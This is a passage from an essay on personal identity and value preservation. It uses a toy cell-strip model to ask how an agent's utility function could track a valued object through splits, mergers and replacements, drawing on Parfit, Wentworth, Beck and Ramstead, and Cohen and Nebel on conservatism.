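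Parfit's main example comes from David Wiggins. Surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have the original person's character and apparent memories. It seems wrong to say that the original person died, because people have survived the loss of half their brain, so the person could have survived if the surgeons had transplanted only one half and destroyed the other. In Parfit's words, "How could a double success be a failure?" The halves are exactly alike, so nothing makes the original person one of the resulting people rather than the other. We could say that the original person is both of them, but they could live at opposite ends of the earth, and we would have to change what we mean by a person.

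Parfit concludes that the original person's relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Parfit (1993) gives the argument in three steps:

1. Identity is one-one, so one person cannot be identical with two different people.
2. What matters in survival need not be one-one.
3. Therefore, identity cannot be what matters.

The argument depends most on its second step, which Parfit supports by comparing someone who regards division as death to someone who regards a drug that doubles their lifespan as death. With division, the extra years run at the same time rather than one after another, but they are still years of life. If this is right, a value about a particular person transfers to each of the people who result from a split, though it doesn't follow that two are worth twice as much as one.

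We could instead insist on identity and add a rule for splits. Parfit describes a rule on which an earlier and a later person are the same if they are psychologically continuous and neither has a rival, meaning someone else alive at the same time who is also continuous with the other. We can apply this rule to the strip by replacing psychological continuity with shared cells, and value the survival of the object in 111110 at 1. Emptying cell 3 gives 110110, which is worth 0 because the two halves are rivals and the original has not survived. Emptying cells 3, 4 and 5 gives 110000, which is worth 1 because the left half has no rival. An agent that followed this rule would therefore rather empty all three cells, destroying the right half, than empty only cell 3.

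Lewis later suggested that we can keep both identity and continuity if two people existed all along and shared one body until the division. On this view, the strip 111110 would contain two objects if somebody later empties cell 3, and one if not. A utility function that counts objects would then depend on what happens later. Parfit replies in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that we cannot consistently hold that both identity and continuity are what matters.

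In Parfit's example of a merger, two people's bodies grow into one. The resulting person keeps their compatible desires, such as one person's plan to visit Venice and the other's to visit Padua. Opposed desires of equal strength cancel out. This is neither clearly survival nor clearly death, so Parfit concludes that what matters in survival can come in degrees.

We must also choose a scale for the degree. When 110110 becomes 111110, all of the left object's cells stay full, but they make up only 2/5 of the merged object. Filling cell 3 is therefore worth 1 if we measure how much of the old object remains, and 2/5 if we measure how much of the new object comes from it. The coin flip is worth 1/2, so filling cell 3 is better than the coin flip on the first scale and worse on the second.

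Parfit also distinguishes direct connections, such as remembering an experience, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of them. The object that drifts from 110000 to 001100 is continuous with the original but no longer shares any cells with it. Parfit considers direct connections more important, which would make a value about a particular object fade as that object changes.

### Tracking an object through changing matter

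To apply any of these views, we first have to find the object at each moment. In his essay *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth asks how a program could follow one flower in a simulation of every molecule in a garden, given a boundary the user draws around it at the start. The program can't follow the molecules, because the flower replaces most of them. It can't watch one place, because the flower may move, and it can't look for something similar, because the flower may wilt and its neighbour may look the same.

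Wentworth proposes choosing a boundary through space and time by how much information crosses it. The information that counts is whatever is relevant to things far away from the boundary, since the rest gets lost in the noise nearby. The right boundary makes this amount a local minimum, so any small change to the boundary would increase it. If the flower moves but the boundary stays behind, the flower is inside the boundary at first and far away later. The arrangement of its cells hardly changes, so the early flower carries a great deal of information about the later one, and all of it counts as crossing the boundary. If the boundary moves with the flower, most of this information stays inside. Wentworth also includes the complexity of the boundary itself in the quantity to be minimized, to exclude boundaries that follow every stray particle.

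The essay does not test the proposal in a simulation, but we can try it on a small invented example. Suppose each object contains a hidden pattern of random bits. Object A has 10 bits and object B has 20, and they merge into one object that thoroughly mixes all 30. If we start with a boundary around A and end it at the merger, A's pattern is outside the boundary afterwards, so 10 bits cross. If we extend the boundary to the whole merged object, 20 bits cross, because B's pattern was outside beforehand. Fewer bits cross if the boundary ends, so it is better to say that A has ended. If we start with a boundary around B, 20 bits cross if we end it and only 10 if we extend it, so B survives. Most people would similarly say that a raindrop ends when it falls into a lake and that the lake survives. But if the patterns are the same size, the same number of bits cross either way, and the method doesn't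 determine whether A survives.

The cells in the strip don't mix. If the bits belong to cells that stay in place, the method can draw a boundary around the left object's old cells after a merger without penalty, so it can treat the left object as a surviving part of the merged one.

Splits are harder to handle. Suppose an object with 10 bits divides into two and gives each half a complete copy, as a bacterium does with its DNA. A boundary that follows only one half incurs a 10-bit penalty, because the other copy is outside. A boundary around both incurs no penalty, so the method scores the two bacteria better as a single scattered object. We can avoid this by counting the other bacterium's hidden pattern as nearby rather than far away. According to the discussion below the essay, a dividing cell has several admissible boundaries, and the choice depends on which variables we count as far away.

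The discussion reaches a similar conclusion about the ship of Theseus. In this puzzle, sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until no originals are left, and then somebody builds a second ship from the discarded planks. By Wentworth's method, the repaired ship is the same ship. The rebuilt ship inherits the structure of the old wood, but perhaps not the positions of the nails or the order of the boards. Whether it also counts as the original depends on whether those details affect any question we care about. If the builders reproduced every molecule, the method would count it as the same ship. But a perfect copy in new wood would carry the same information, so information alone gives us no reason to prefer the original timber.

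*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents a working algorithm for a related task. It labels each small element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary, or outside. The labels can change over time, but an element can't go directly from inside to outside. The algorithm looks for labels that make the large-scale behaviour as simple as possible. In small experiments, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse and a simulated cell, among other systems. The fuse is a good test because the flame moves along it and consists of different matter at each moment.

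The algorithm can handle several objects by giving each its own set of labels. When two similar objects merge, the result could keep either object's labels. Simplicity might favour using an existing set over inventing a new one, but if the two objects were mirror images, it would not favour either one's labels. Beck and Ramstead also classify objects by how their boundaries behave, regardless of what is inside. This suits general values, but it would assign two portraits to the same type if they affected their surroundings in the same way, whoever painted them.

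### Replacing a thing with a better one

Even if we could track every object perfectly, we would still need to know why somebody values a particular one. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. It distinguishes valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes Cohen's argument that somebody who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the original as a mere vessel for beauty.

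Such a bias can be part of a utility function. Suppose each full cell is worth 1, and we could replace the object in 110000 with a new one in 000111, raising the total length from 2 to 3. If the survival of the original is worth a bonus b, we should keep it whenever b is greater than 1. Nebel treats Cohen's reason to preserve things as one that other reasons can outweigh, which corresponds to a finite bonus. But we need the counterparts C to determine when the bonus applies, and whether it applies after a split or merger depends on what makes the original valuable.

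If we value a particular thing on Cohen's grounds, we need to know whether it still exists. Nebel objects that this view protects replacements too. Suppose we discover that a book we took to be the lost second part of Aristotle's *Poetics* is by Averroes, and that destroying this book would let us recover the original. Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep the Averroes but none to recover the Aristotle. Similarly, an agent that lost track of an object and mistakenly started following a substitute would have a reason to preserve the substitute.

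Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to people's attachments, which are painful to sever. The missing information is then about the person. The value transfers to a mended vase if the owner of its two pieces is equally attached to it, but not if the owner can't bear to look at it. This could settle whether value transfers in mergers where the facts about the object don't. Nebel objects to a similar view on the grounds that we can have reason to preserve things that nobody is attached to, such as an unexplored wilderness.

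Nebel himself proposes that we should preserve some things because preserving them is good for them. On this view, a replacement does not make up for the loss, because what is good for the new thing does not benefit the old one. After a merger, we would have to ask whether merging was good for the left object. That question makes sense for a person and perhaps for a friendship, but it makes little sense for a row of full cells.

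### Whether causal facts can settle identity

All of this is necessary because even the right causal model cannot determine which object is which. The strip 110011, for example, stays the same from step to step. Suppose one program, Steady, always calls the left object A and the right object B. Another, Swap, starts with the same names but exchanges them at every step. Both programs predict the same strips. They also agree about interventions if we translate the names, because removing the left object after one step means removing A in Steady and B in Swap.

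The same holds for any program. Suppose the agreement condition

τ(Low(s, i)) = High(τ(s), ω(i))

holds, and we rename the variables after the act. If we write σ for the renaming, we can apply it to both sides:

σ(τ(Low(s, i))) = σ(High(τ(s), ω(i))).

The left side is now a new abstraction map for the final states, and the right side is a new program. They agree exactly when the old ones did. A condition that only compares predictions therefore can't distinguish the two programs, however many interventions it covers. But the choice of program matters if somebody calls the object that starts on the left A and wants A to survive. If we have to remove one object after the first step, Steady implies that we should remove the one on the right, and Swap implies that we should remove the one on the left.

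Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee has the same limit. They prove that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, but not that the two use the same labels. For example, a variable that records which of two objects is heavier works as well as one that records which is lighter.

The locality condition from the earlier section requires an untouched object to keep its variable, so applying it to every step would exclude Swap. But we added that condition ourselves, and it doesn't follow from agreement between the models.

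One reply is that history and continuity are causal facts. If we had emptied cells 1 and 2 before a step, the left object would be missing after it, while emptying cells 5 and 6 would have made no difference to that object. The left object therefore continues the earlier left object, whatever we call it. Swap contains the same information, because whether A is present depends on whether B was present earlier, and we can follow this dependence instead of the name.

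This reply also explains why an exact duplicate need not be the same object. Parfit notes that we can distinguish identity from exact similarity by requiring causal continuity. If somebody empties cells 1 and 2 and later fills them regardless of what was there before, the new object does not depend on the old one, so it is a replacement. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of value. A utility function over whole runs can include this source of value, because a run includes the object's history.

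The reply works against arbitrary renaming, but it does not settle every case. Suppose the person who rebuilds the left object first looks at cells 1 and 2 and later restores whatever was there. The new object then depends on the old one, as a forgery depends on the original painting. To exclude the new object, we have to decide which causal routes count. A copy of Aristotle's lost book would preserve what most readers value, while a copy of a statue might not. The causal facts about how each copy was made do not determine which kind of copying is good enough.

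Causal facts can also be symmetrical. If we had removed the left object from 110110 before filling cell 3, the result would have been 001110, and removing the right object instead would have given 111000. Either way, one object of length 3 remains, so the merged object depends on the two old objects in the same way. Further experiments on the strip would not reveal which of them it is. We can adopt a convention, give each a share of the value, or follow Parfit and care about the connections rather than identity.

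A causal fact about the past, such as which painting is the original and which is a perfect copy, may make no difference to the future. Somebody who values the original left object of 110011 needs a model that records the object's history, even though the record never improves a prediction. If nobody recorded it, there may still be a fact about which object is the original, but we can only estimate how likely each object is to be the original and act on that estimate.
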